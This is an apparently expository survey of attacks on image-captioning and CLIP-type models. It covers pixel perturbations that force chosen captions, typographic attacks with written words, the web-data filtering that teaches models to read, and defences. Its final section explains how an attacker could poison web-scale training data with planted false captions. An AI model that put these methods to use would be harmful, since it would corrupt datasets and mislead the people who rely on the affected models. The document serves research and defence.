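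Take an invented photograph of a dog and two possible five-word captions, leaving out the stop marker. The probabilities are also invented.

| Position | True caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (0.9) | a (0.9) |
| 2 | dog (0.6) | cat (0.3) |
| 3 | with (0.5) | on (0.6) |
| 4 | a (0.9) | a (0.9) |
| 5 | frisbee (0.8) | bed (0.4) |
| Product | 0.194 | 0.058 |

If a perturbation swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" at position 2 and changes nothing else, the true caption's probability drops to 0.097 and the false one's rises to 0.117, so the captioner writes "a cat on a bed". Three words change, although the perturbation affected only one position. "On" was already the most likely word after "a cat", but the decoder chose "dog" for the unaltered picture, so it never had to choose a word to follow "a cat".

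Mixing the two captions is harder. Suppose "with" has a probability of 0.1 after "a cat", and "frisbee" has a probability of 0.2 after "a cat with a". Even after the swap, "a cat with a frisbee" has a probability of only about 0.01, and an attacker who wanted that sentence would have to raise the probabilities of two more words. Because the decoder has learned which words go together, an attacker can produce a common sentence more easily than an odd one.

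In a real captioner, the picture influences every word, so the later words do not depend on the first noun alone. Xu and colleagues showed this by fixing some words of the target caption and letting the decoder choose the rest. In one example from their *Supplementary Material*, they fixed only "a man" at the start of the caption for a photograph of an airplane in the sky, and Show-and-Tell produced "A man in a black shirt is flying a kite." The added words suit both a man and a picture of something in the sky. When they forced "cat sitting" onto a photograph of a train, another captioner wrote "A cat sitting on top of a train." A false noun thus influences the rest of the caption, but the words the attacker leaves free still reflect the real scene.

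Some of the attacks failed because certain word pairs were common in the training captions. In one, Xu and colleagues targeted a caption describing people "playing", followed by any word, then "game of soccer". "Playing soccer" is so frequent in those captions that the decoder put "soccer" in the gap and continued with "in a field" instead of "game of soccer".

Fluency also depends on what the attacker optimises. When Xu and colleagues lowered the probability of the original caption without specifying a replacement, the two examples they show were ungrammatical. They argue that any meaningful caption has far more meaningless word strings near it than meaningful ones, so an attack without a target caption usually produces nonsense. They also inferred that the captioners had learned grammar poorly. Two examples are weak evidence for that, but they suggest that the convincing false captions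 are fluent because their targets were well chosen.

### Changing the label and changing the features

Show-and-Tell's encoder began as an image classifier, and methods for fooling classifiers already existed. Chen and colleagues tested whether pictures that fool the classifier also fool the captioner. They altered 800 ImageNet photographs to make Inception-v3 assign a chosen label, using I-FGSM (an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method) and C&W (an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner). Both methods produced the chosen label every time, but the captioner gave a caption related to that label for only 34.5% of the I-FGSM pictures and 22.4% of the C&W pictures. The criterion for a related caption was loose. For the label "broccoli", any caption that mentioned food counted.

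Chen and colleagues concluded that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. But Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues controlled captions by attacking only the encoder, with no knowledge of the decoder (*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, 2021). The two results are compatible because changing a classifier's label is different from changing an encoder's features.

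A classifier applies one more layer to the encoder's feature vector $v$, which computes a score $w_k\cdot v+b_k$ for each label $k$, and picks the label with the highest score. The captioner discards this layer and passes $v$, or features from a slightly earlier layer, to the decoder. A label attack only has to move $v$ until the target label's score is the highest, and many vectors that meet this condition don't resemble the features of any real picture of the target.

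Suppose an encoder represents the photograph of the dog with three features, (5, 3, 4). The classifier uses the first as its score for "dog" and the second as its score for "cat", and ignores the third, which is high for outdoor scenes. A label attack that moves the vector to (4, 4.1, 4) changes the label to "cat". If a photograph of a cat on a bed gives (1, 6, 0), the attacked vector is 5.3 away from it but only 1.5 away from the original. A decoder that receives the attacked vector will probably still describe a dog outdoors. Raising the "cat" score further would not help much, since the third feature would stay at 4.

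The captioner's training supports this account. Vinyals and colleagues found that it often got colours right, as in "A blue and yellow train", only after they had trained the encoder together with the decoder. They suggested that an encoder trained only on ImageNet's categories may discard colour, which does little to distinguish those categories but can matter in a caption. The extra training may also have weakened the label attacks directly, because Chen and colleagues probably computed them on the original classifier, whose weights differed slightly from the captioner's.

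Aafaq and colleagues aimed at the features themselves. The attacker picks a target picture $I_t$, not a sentence, and looks for a perturbation $p$ that gives the source picture $I_s$ the same features:

$$\min_p\;\lVert\phi(I_s+p)-\phi(I_t)\rVert_2^2,$$

where φ computes the chosen layer of the encoder. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the perturbation, and limited its strength with a scaling factor. The generator always receives the same fixed pattern as its input, so it apparently learns one perturbation for a whole class of pictures, much like the universal perturbations that fooled classifiers. If the match is close, the decoder receives nearly the same vector as it would from the target picture, and writes nearly the same caption.

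The table compares the attacks on Show-and-Tell.

| Attack | What it aims to change | Test of success | Success rate | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, run by Chen and colleagues | The label | A word related to the label | 22.4% | 2.870 |
| I-FGSM, run by Chen and colleagues | The label | A word related to the label | 34.5% | 15.596 |
| Aafaq and colleagues | The features | The target picture's exact caption | 64.1% | 6.555 |
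| Show-and-Fool | The caption | The exact chosen caption | 95.8% | 2.213 |

Aafaq and colleagues report a success rate of 66.7% when they compare their attack with the label attacks, but their detailed results give that number for Show-Attend-and-Tell and 64.1% for Show-and-Tell. With either figure, the feature attack did far better than the label attacks on a much stricter test. On a looser test using METEOR, a wording score that accepts synonyms, it succeeded on Show-and-Tell 90.1% of the time. The threshold for that test was so low that "a dog that is laying down on ground" would have passed for a target caption about a black and white dog next to a bottle.

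The size of the decoder made little difference to the attack's effect. Aafaq and colleagues built two plain captioners that differed only in the size of the decoder's internal state, which was 512 numbers in one and 2,048 in the other. Their strongest perturbation cut the CIDEr score from 77.0 to 10.1 with the smaller decoder and from 67.9 to 8.6 with the larger one.

The low success of the label attacks is therefore no evidence that a decoder protects a captioner. Faint changes to the pixels can move the encoder's features most of the way to those of an unrelated picture, as expected from the linear argument, in which many small changes add up. The attacker needs to know the encoder, but captioners often reuse published ones. Researchers later applied the same idea to captioners built on CLIP.

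### Exact words in exact places

Xu and colleagues set themselves a harder task than the keyword attack. They fixed certain words at certain positions and left the other positions free, calling the free words latent. The attacker wants a high total probability for the fixed words, whatever fills the gaps:

$$P(S_{\text{fixed}}\mid I+\delta)=\sum_{S_{\text{free}}}P(S_{\text{fixed}},S_{\text{free}}\mid I+\delta).$$

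The sum includes every possible way to fill the gaps, and any word in the vocabulary can fill a gap. Xu and colleagues kept only the three most likely words for each gap, so three gaps give 27 fillings. Their main method, generalized expectation maximization (GEM), alternates between estimating which words the decoder would put in the gaps for the current picture and adjusting the picture to make the fixed words more probable on average over those fillings. A second method fills the gaps with the most likely words and adjusts the picture to raise the target's score above that of the highest-scoring alternative.

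They attacked three captioners, using five target captions for each of 1,000 COCO photographs. The captioners were Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell, and one trained by self-critical sequence training (SCST), a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for the quality of its whole caption. The table gives GEM's success rates.

| Free words in the target | Show-Attend-and-Tell | SCST | Show-and-Tell |
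|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.2% | 44.0% |
| One | 91.5% | 91.7% | 50.3% |
| Two | 75.9% | 74.4% | 40.9% |
| Three | 56.0% | 51.8% | 34.1% |

On the first two captioners, each additional free word made the attack less successful. The attack does not constrain free words, and whatever the decoder writes in their place changes the probabilities of the fixed words that follow. SCST, which rewards whole sentences, left the captioner as easy to mislead as the word-by-word loss did. This is not surprising, since neither objective penalises errors on altered pictures.

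Show-and-Tell looks much more robust in this table, although Show-and-Fool had obtained exact captions from it 95.8% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from how hard each team searched. Chen and colleagues tuned the constant $c$ separately for every picture, whereas Xu and colleagues kept the balance between success and distortion fixed. When Xu and colleagues ran Show-and-Fool's logit loss with a fixed balance, its success rate dropped to 65.9%. GEM reached 71.3% on the same copy of the captioner, but with about a third more distortion. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, a stricter penalty on distortion also reduced GEM's success on complete captions from 99.3% to 41.3%.

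Xu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to Show-and-Tell's design. The other two captioners supply image features at every word, but Show-and-Tell supplies them only once, so the gradient for its seventh word must pass back through all the earlier steps before it reaches the image. Consistent with this, attack success on Show-and-Tell declined from the first words to the later ones. Vinyals and colleagues had already found that, in ordinary training, supplying the image at every step made their captions worse because the decoder could exploit noise in the image.

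The decoder's design affects how easily an attacker can find a perturbation, but it gives little protection against the feature attack, which needs no gradient from the decoder. Aafaq and colleagues achieved similar rates of exact matches with this attack on both designs, 64.1% on Show-and-Tell and 66.7% on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

### Transfer from one captioner to another

Chen and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between captioners by computing perturbations on Show-and-Tell and giving the altered pictures to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which also started from Inception-v3 but ended training with different weights. They used METEOR to compare the resulting captions with both the target caption and the caption of the unaltered picture. With low settings for the constant $c$ and the margin κ, the average distortion was 3.268 and the captions were closer to the original (0.201) than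 to the target (0.138). With the highest settings, they were closer to the target (0.232) than to the original (0.110). The two models' captions for unaltered photographs scored only 0.300 against each other, so 0.232 is fairly close to the highest score one could expect.

Making an attack on Show-and-Tell transfer to another captioner required a distortion of 21.8, or about 5.4 grey levels per pixel value, roughly ten times as much as attacking Show-and-Tell alone. Chen and colleagues called their adversarial images highly transferable, which is fair for the general scene if the attacker can accept the larger change.

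Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after testing transfer between each pair of their three captioners, in both directions. At most 2.3% of the altered pictures made a second captioner produce the exact target caption, and almost none did so when transferred from Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell. The share of the target's words that appeared in the right positions never exceeded 29%.

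The papers' different measures of success explain much of their disagreement. Chen and colleagues' bathroom picture, which both captioners described as a man on a surfboard, fails the test that requires an exact match with the target caption. Show-Attend-and-Tell's caption has just three of the target's ten words in the right position, yet it is a false description of a bathroom. In this period, an attacker could therefore make a captioner with secret weights describe a false scene, but could hardly dictate its wording.

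### Weakness without web text

All of these captioners learned to write from hand-written captions for roughly a hundred thousand photographs. CLIP's training set had nearly a thousand times as many image-text pairs as COCO's training split. Captioners can therefore be manipulated even if they were not trained on web-scale data or mismatched alt-text.

Noisy captions could still make captioners easier to manipulate. SBU, a noisier dataset of a million Flickr photographs with their owners' descriptions, was already available, and Vinyals and colleagues had trained a captioner on it in 2014. But none of the attack studies compared such a captioner with an otherwise identical one trained on COCO, so their results cannot isolate the effect of noise. They also cannot establish whether the encoder-decoder design contributes to the weakness, because every captioner they attacked had it. However,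 the attack on image features succeeded through the encoder alone, and image classifiers fail in much the same way, so the encoder and its ordinary training are more likely causes than the decoder.

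## Noise in web image-text data and the weaknesses it teaches, 2018–2026

Training on web text may give captioning models additional weaknesses, though models trained without it can also be misled. One weakness that researchers have documented in detail is that models trained on web image-text pairs often report the words written in a picture instead of the scene around them.

### From paid annotators to web pages

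Having to pay annotators for every picture kept COCO to about 120,000 images. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) collected alt-text instead for *Conceptual Captions*, which has more than ten times as many images. According to Google Research's announcement, they started with over 5 billion images from roughly a billion English web pages and rejected 99.94% of the images.

*Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes the filters, which removed images with extreme proportions or offensive content, text that did not look like a sentence, and pairs whose text did not match the labels that Google's image-recognition software gave the picture. In the remaining text, software replaced both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" with "actor", deleted dates and masked digits, because a captioner can hardly learn to recognise every person and place by name.

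Later builders gave up much of this care in exchange for size. Many of them replaced the hand-made rules with a CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the vectors that a trained CLIP model computes for an image $I$ and its text $T$. They keep a pair if

$$\cos\big(f(I),\,g(T)\big)\ge\tau,$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder and τ is a threshold that the builder chooses.

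| Dataset | Year | Pairs | How the builders selected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | Strict rules for image, text and their match; names and dates replaced or deleted |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12.4 million | Looser rules for image and text; only people's names replaced |
| CLIP's training set | 2021 | 400 million | OpenAI's own collection and cleaning |
| ALIGN's training set | 2021 | Over 1 billion | None of the costly filtering behind Conceptual Captions |
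| LAION-400M | 2021 | 400 million | CLIP score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion in English | CLIP score of at least 0.28 for the English part |
| DataComp | 2023 | 12.8 billion in the largest unfiltered pool | Top 30% by CLIP score, or any filter a researcher wants to test |

Google trained ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, on noisy data. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning* presents this as a deliberate choice, since cleaning limits how large a dataset can grow. In 2022, the Korean company Kakao Brain released COYO-700M, which has about 700 million pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives LAION-400M's threshold as 0.3, while *T-MARS* (2023) gives it as 0.281.

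CLIP filtering removed most of the candidate data for LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* reports that about 50 billion image-text pairs went into the filter, and *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that 5.85 billion came out. The filter is cheap because nobody has to be paid to read the captions. But it keeps the pairs that CLIP scores highly, so any bias in CLIP can pass into models later trained on the data.

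### What is wrong with the text

Page authors write alt-text for their own readers, and much of it is true but describes the image poorly. In BLIP's training data, a photograph of a potted plant on a pile of rocks came with the text "in front of a house door in Reichenfels, Austria", which gives the location but doesn't mention the plant.

Other text names things that the picture doesn't show. A photograph of a large building with many windows had the text "the current castle was built in 1180, replacing a 9th century wooden castle". A model could perhaps learn from this pair what castles look like, but not how to see the date or the earlier castle.

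Some text is boilerplate written for search engines. One entry in Conceptual 12M starts with "#jellyfish #blue #ocean #pretty" and then lists wallpapers and signs of the zodiac. The stricter rules of Conceptual Captions would have removed it for having too many nouns and no prepositions. Other text repeats words visible in the image, which is common with book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides.

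Few studies have measured how common these faults are. Changpinyo and colleagues asked two annotators to rate 100 pairs from Conceptual 12M on a five-point scale, and 76.6% of the texts fitted their image well, compared with 90.3% for Conceptual Captions. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Conceptual 12M's looser rules also give a captioner the chance to learn words such as "mangosteen", which appears 212 times in that dataset but never in Conceptual Captions.

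The best figures on this noise are for captions that copy text from the image. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, and found text in 54.6% of them. Across the dataset, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, or about 30% after allowing for letters the software had misread. They call a caption that repeats at least one word from its image a parrot caption. Their introduction says over 90% of captions are parrot captions, but by their own counts the share is 61% for images that contain text, or a third of all images.

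### Rewriting the captions

The most direct remedy for bad text is to write better text, as Li and colleagues did for BLIP. They trained a first model on the noisy pairs, then fine-tuned two copies of it on COCO. One copy, the captioner, learned to write captions in the style of COCO's annotators through the captioning loss. The other, the filter, learned to judge whether a text matches an image. The captioner wrote one new caption for every web image, and the filter discarded any new caption or original text that it judged not to match. Li and colleagues then added the human-annotated pairs and trained a new model from scratch on the result.

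The gains are clearest on NoCaps, a test with many kinds of objects that COCO lacks. The table gives CIDEr scores for models of the same size with no further training for NoCaps.

| Training images | Text | NoCaps CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Original | 102.2 |
| 14 million | Rewritten and filtered | 105.1 |
| 129 million | Original | 105.4 |
| 129 million | Rewritten and filtered | 106.3 |
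| 129 million | Rewritten and filtered by larger models | 109.6 |

Cleaning the smaller set helped almost as much as adding 115 million more images with their original text. Rewriting and filtering each helped on its own, but they worked best together.

The filter is not independent of the captioner. In Li and colleagues' main method, which fine-tuned the captioner and filter as separate copies of the same model, the filter rejected 25% of the new captions. When the two shared weights during fine-tuning, the filter rejected only 8%, and the final model performed slightly worse. Sharing weights probably made the filter more likely to accept the captioner's mistakes.

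The method also depends on having some clean captions. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) tried the rewriting step with web data alone and found it only slightly better than plain filtering. During training, the paper's own method uses CLIP similarity to account for how well each image matches its text, and this gave better captions than rewriting did.

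Rewriting captions has since become a way to prepare whole datasets. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) supplies new captions for 19 million LAION images to train image generators. It also cites an estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images, which new captions do not remove. Rewriting may leave fewer irrelevant captions, but the new ones all share the tendencies of the model that wrote them. If writing in an image can mislead that model, the resulting errors may enter the new captions.

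### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP learned to read without anyone setting out to teach it, and Alec Radford, who developed the model, was the first to notice. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) later reported that some units in its image encoder respond to a concept in several forms. OpenAI describes one that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

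A typographic attack places written words in an image so that the model reports the words instead of the scene. Goh and colleagues first stuck handwritten labels on household objects. To measure the effect, they printed a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often CLIP's top label became the one they wanted. Before the attack, CLIP's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" printed over the dog, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

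| Word in the image | Label the attacker wanted | Success rate | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | 7.6% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | 8.3% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.4% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | 7.0% |

These rates are near the upper end of what the attack can do, because Goh and colleagues searched for words that worked well. They matter for captioners because a simple classifier assigned the labels from the image encoder's features, without using CLIP's text encoder. The written word had therefore changed the features themselves, and a captioner's decoder would receive those features. "Meow" is also not the name of any ImageNet label, so the encoder was doing more than matching strings of letters.

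A typographic attack needs no gradients, no access to the model and no computer. But anyone who looks at the picture can see it, whereas a perturbation of a few grey levels is invisible. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the attack works only on models that have multimodal neurons. An ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet labels is unlikely to develop them. Since perturbations fool both kinds of model, the weakness to typographic attacks is more likely to have been learned from web data.

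Contrastive training rewards a model for reading when the text paired with an image repeats words in the image. Suppose a batch pairs the cover of a novel with the novel's title. Recognising that the picture shows a book isn't enough to tell which book title in the batch matches it, but reading the cover is. The more such pairs a dataset contains, the more a model can lower its loss by reading instead of recognising objects.

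CLIP-score filtering increases the share of pairs whose captions copy words shown in the image. When Lin and colleagues painted over the writing in LAION images, the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they used text masks from other images instead, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. LAION's threshold for English text was 0.28, so many of these pairs probably passed only because of the writing. Conceptual 12M, which was built without CLIP scores, has a lower rate of copied words (6.2%, against 15.4% for LAION-2B), though its other filtering rules may explain some of that difference.

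### Training with and without copied text

Lin and colleagues tested how parrot captions affect a model by training the same CLIP designs on different selections from LAION-2B. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 encoder, training on a random selection gave 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 40.9% when none of the training images contained writing and 12.9% when all of them did.

Writing in the images caused little of this damage by itself. In a smaller trial, a model with a transformer encoder was trained on 3 million pairs in which every image contained writing but no caption repeated any of it. Its accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 13.1% for training on randomly selected pairs. When every word of each caption also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.3%, because the model learned to match letters and gained almost no ability to recognise objects.

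Some of the worst training pairs had the highest CLIP scores. One set contained pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 when the writing in the image was painted over. Before the change, their scores averaged 0.376, well above LAION's threshold, yet a ResNet-50 model trained on them reached less than 1% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose when the writing was painted over had a lower average, 0.319, but training on them produced 18.1% accuracy.

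Lin and colleagues provided the most direct evidence about a captioner by repeating the comparison with BLIP. They pre-trained BLIP on 3 million pairs at a time, then fine-tuned it for two captioning tests: COCO, whose captions describe scenes, and TextCaps, where good captions have to report what is written in the picture.

| Pairs used for pre-training | COCO CIDEr | TextCaps CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
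| Random selection | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| No writing in any image | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Writing in every image | 108.9 | 92.1 |
| Writing in every image, none repeated in the caption | 116.3 | 44.6 |
| Writing in every image, at least 30% of caption words repeated | 104.9 | 96.9 |

BLIP learned a great deal about reading from parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image, but little from merely seeing images that contained text. Parrot captions also made it worse at describing scenes, but removing all of them from a dataset would remove most of what teaches a captioner to read street signs or medicine labels.

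Lin and colleagues tested how well these models read, but did not attack any of them. They showed a model an image of a single word on a blank background and measured how similar its vector for the image was to its vector for the word. A CLIP model they trained on 107 million LAION pairs with no visible writing in the images averaged 0.163, against 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It also scored 52.6% on ImageNet against 63.3%, though it had only about a quarter as many training pairs.

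### Noise or the filter

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tests the attack that Lin and colleagues left out. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The dataset has 1,162 images, with 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. Westerhoff and colleagues also made a second version in which the note's colour covers the word, removing the attack but leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Each model had to choose between the object and the word as the label. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average.

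They also compared models with the same design, ViT-B/16, that different datasets had produced. CommonPool is DataComp's pool of web pairs before filtering.

| Training data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, text contains an ImageNet class name | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, image resembles ImageNet images | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic rules on language and size | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, no further filter | 88.7% |
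| CommonPool, LAION's language and CLIP-score filter | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, CLIP score only | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 69.0% |

The unfiltered pool produced one of the more robust models, which would be unexpected if noise in general caused the weakness. Selecting the image-text pairs that CLIP scored highest lowered accuracy under attack by 17.5 points. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter passes on the weakness of the CLIP model that computes the scores. This is consistent with what Lin and colleagues found about the highest-scoring pairs.

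The results in *DataComp* (2023) make it unlikely that the robust models are robust only because they are worse at everything, including reading. At this scale, the more robust model, trained on images selected by content, was slightly better at recognising objects, scoring 57.2% on ImageNet against 55.3% for the model trained on data selected by LAION's filter. However, selecting images that resemble ImageNet gives the more robust model an advantage on that test. Averaged over all of DataComp's tests, it scored slightly lower, at 47.6% against 50.1%.

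The filter is not the only way a model can acquire the weakness. OpenAI collected the training data for its CLIP models before CLIP existed, so no CLIP score could have shaped it, yet its transformer models averaged only 43.6% under attack. Outsiders cannot count the parrot captions in that data because OpenAI has not released it. The amount of data may also matter, because training on DataComp's recommended selection gave 80.1% at the scale in the table and 68.4% at the next scale up.

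The two studies also rank the models differently. By Lin and colleagues' measure, the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B reads text in images better than OpenAI's CLIP (0.368 against 0.317), yet in SCAM, models trained on LAION-2B resist the attack much better than OpenAI's. The measures capture different things, since a model can read a sticky note on a clock and still give the clock more weight. Cosine similarities from separately trained models also may not be comparable. Lin and colleagues' training experiments are strong evidence that models learn to read from captions that copy the text in images, but how often a model follows the written word also depends on how well it recognises the object.

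Model design also affects accuracy under attack. Among models trained on LAION-2B, one with 32-pixel patches had 74.7% accuracy under attack, while a similar model with 16-pixel patches had 69.2%, perhaps because smaller patches preserve the shapes of letters. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different contrastive loss, did better than CLIP on the same data (75.8% against 69.0%). Model size showed no clear relation to the drop in accuracy.

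### Current models and the cost of a defence

General vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to a large language model, can write captions as well as answer questions. Westerhoff and colleagues gave eleven of them the same images and asked whether each image showed the object or the thing named on the note.

| Model | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
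| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scores only 33.9% when CLIP's own text encoder is used to pick the label. The image features must still contain enough information about the object, and the larger language model uses it better. Here a stronger decoder partly compensates for a weak encoder, which counts against a simple version of the claim that a decoder makes models easier to manipulate. But when Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in their tests, robustness did not clearly improve and overall performance fell.

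The newest of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Models in this test also choose between two answers, which is quite different from writing a caption freely. A captioner could correctly describe an image as "a clock beside a note that says taxi" or make a serious mistake and call it "a taxi", and SCAM does not measure how often each happens.

Some defences filter the training data. *T-MARS* masks the text in each image before computing the CLIP score of the image and its caption, so a pair can't pass the filter on that text alone. This requires finding the text but not reading it. A rival method removes images whose text overlaps with the caption, which takes ten times as much computation as masking, according to *T-MARS*. Neither method helps a model that has already been trained.

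*Dyslexify* (2025) defends existing models without new training by finding the parts of CLIP that respond to written words and suppressing them while the model runs. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also looks for such parts and adjusts their attention weights. Applying this method to the image encoders of several vision-language models made their answers to questions under attack substantially more accurate. Suppressing these parts could make a captioner worse at reporting signs and labels, just as BLIP's TextCaps scores fell when Lin and colleagues removed writing from the training data.

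*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits the image and leaves the model unchanged. It finds writing in the image that is likely to influence the answer, replaces it with two different pieces of irrelevant text, and asks the model about each edited image. If the answers agree, they probably come from the scene. On four vision-language models, the method had a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%. It works with models behind a commercial service, but every question requires several runs. It also relies on the question to decide which writing is irrelevant. A request for a caption gives little guidance, because a good caption can include writing from the image, such as the name of a shop on its front.

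A defence against words written in images doesn't have to make a model worse at reading. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models improved both robustness to such words and scores on reading tests. The model needs to distinguish what a picture shows from what is written in it, and a caption that only repeats the writing gives it no examples of the difference.

### Captions about things nobody can see

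Text such as the history of the castle might cause a different fault. If the picture gives no information about the next word, the decoder can only predict it from the words before it. The decoder might then keep relying on previous words when it captions new pictures and mention things that are not there, which researchers call hallucination.

The captioning loss shows why this could happen. Write $H$ for entropy, the average uncertainty about a word, and $S_{<t}$ for the words before position $t$. The most that the picture can do to lower the average loss at that position is

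$$H(S_t\mid S_{<t})-H(S_t\mid I,S_{<t}),$$

the uncertainty without the picture minus the uncertainty with it. After "the current castle was built in", the photograph hardly narrows down the year, so this difference is close to zero. The decoder gets the lowest loss by giving each year the probability it has in similar sentences, and training gives it no reason to look at the picture for that word.

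Problems arise when the decoder cannot tell a loose caption from a precise one. Take invented numbers for photographs of empty tables. Suppose that 70% of the captions are precise and continue "a table with a" with "cup" 2% of the time, while the other 30% come from shops that describe how a customer might use the table, and continue with "cup" 40% of the time. The decoder learns the mixture,

$$0.7\times0.02+0.3\times0.40=0.134,$$

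which is nearly seven times the probability that precise captions alone would teach. Whether it actually writes "cup" depends on how probable the other words are, but it is more likely to do so.

Conceptual Captions replaced names with general terms, which only partly solves the problem of captions naming people a model can't identify from the image. "Actor" is easier to predict than "Harrison Ford", but a face doesn't reveal an occupation either. A captioner may learn to write "actor" for anyone in evening dress in front of a row of photographers.

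These studies measure the effect of noise indirectly. BLIP's rewritten captions raised its CIDEr score on NoCaps, and the noise-aware captioner also benefited from accounting for how well each image matched its text. But CIDEr compares wording and does not count invented objects, so part of the gain may come from writing more like human annotators. Carefully written captions also do not prevent guessing, since captioners trained on COCO still completed sentences from common word pairs such as "playing soccer".

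Loose captions may cause hallucination without making adversarial perturbations more effective. If a decoder chooses a word without using the image, an attacker can't control that word by changing pixels. But heavy reliance on word statistics could also help an attacker, who might change one noun and let the decoder complete a plausible but false sentence. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

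Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, come closest to connecting text quality with resistance to perturbations. They fine-tuned CLIP on perturbed ImageNet pictures, using detailed machine-written captions to choose the perturbations. Earlier methods had used short class labels or no text. With perturbations limited to 4/255, their model had the best average accuracy under attack of the methods they compared, and the best result on 12 of 16 other datasets. Captions that described the properties of objects helped more than captions that only named them. Because the experiment tested better text in a form of adversarial training, it does not show that noisy text makes an ordinary captioner easier to perturb.

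To test directly whether noisy web text makes captioners easier to manipulate, researchers could train the same captioner design twice on the same images, once with the original web text and once with rewritten captions, and compare how large a perturbation an attacker needs to manipulate each model. BLIP's two versions of its 14-million-image dataset would suit this test well, but Li and colleagues compared the resulting models only on ordinary photographs.

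## False image-text pairs planted in training data, 2021–2026

An attacker may be able to put a false caption into a dataset gathered from the web just by publishing a page and waiting for a crawler to collect it. Nobody reads the image-text pairs before training, and the automatic filters are designed to remove useless text, not hostile text. To put a false caption into COCO, an attacker would have had to deceive the people who commissioned and collected the captions.

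Web datasets already contain many mismatched captions, and models learn well in spite of them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that neural networks tolerate much random error in their training data, yet a tiny amount of deliberate error can produce a chosen mistake. This is probably because accidental errors are unrelated. If alt-text labels one dog a sofa and another a wedding, the two errors push the model's weights in different directions and largely cancel. An attacker repeats the same error, so its effects add up.

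### One picture with many false captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were by their own account the first to test poisoning on models like CLIP. Their simpler attack aims at one picture. Suppose the picture $x'$ shows a dog and the attacker wants the model to label it "basketball". The attacker adds pairs to the training data that match this picture with captions $c_1,\dots,c_k$ about basketball. Contrastive training then raises the similarity of every planted pair, that is, the terms of

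$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(f(x'),\,g(c_j)\big),$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. If the picture's vector moves far enough towards the captions, the model will take the dog for a basketball.

However, the attacker cannot choose whether training raises these terms by moving the picture's vector or the captions' vectors. If the captions' vectors move, the model would still label the dog correctly. Varied captions make this less likely, because one movement of the picture's vector improves all $k$ terms at once. Moving the captions takes a separate movement for each one, and many of those would worsen the match between similar captions and real pictures of basketball. Carlini and Terzis found their captions by searching the dataset for the target label. Some fitted badly, such as one about a hoop with no net beside a rural home, but most were close enough.

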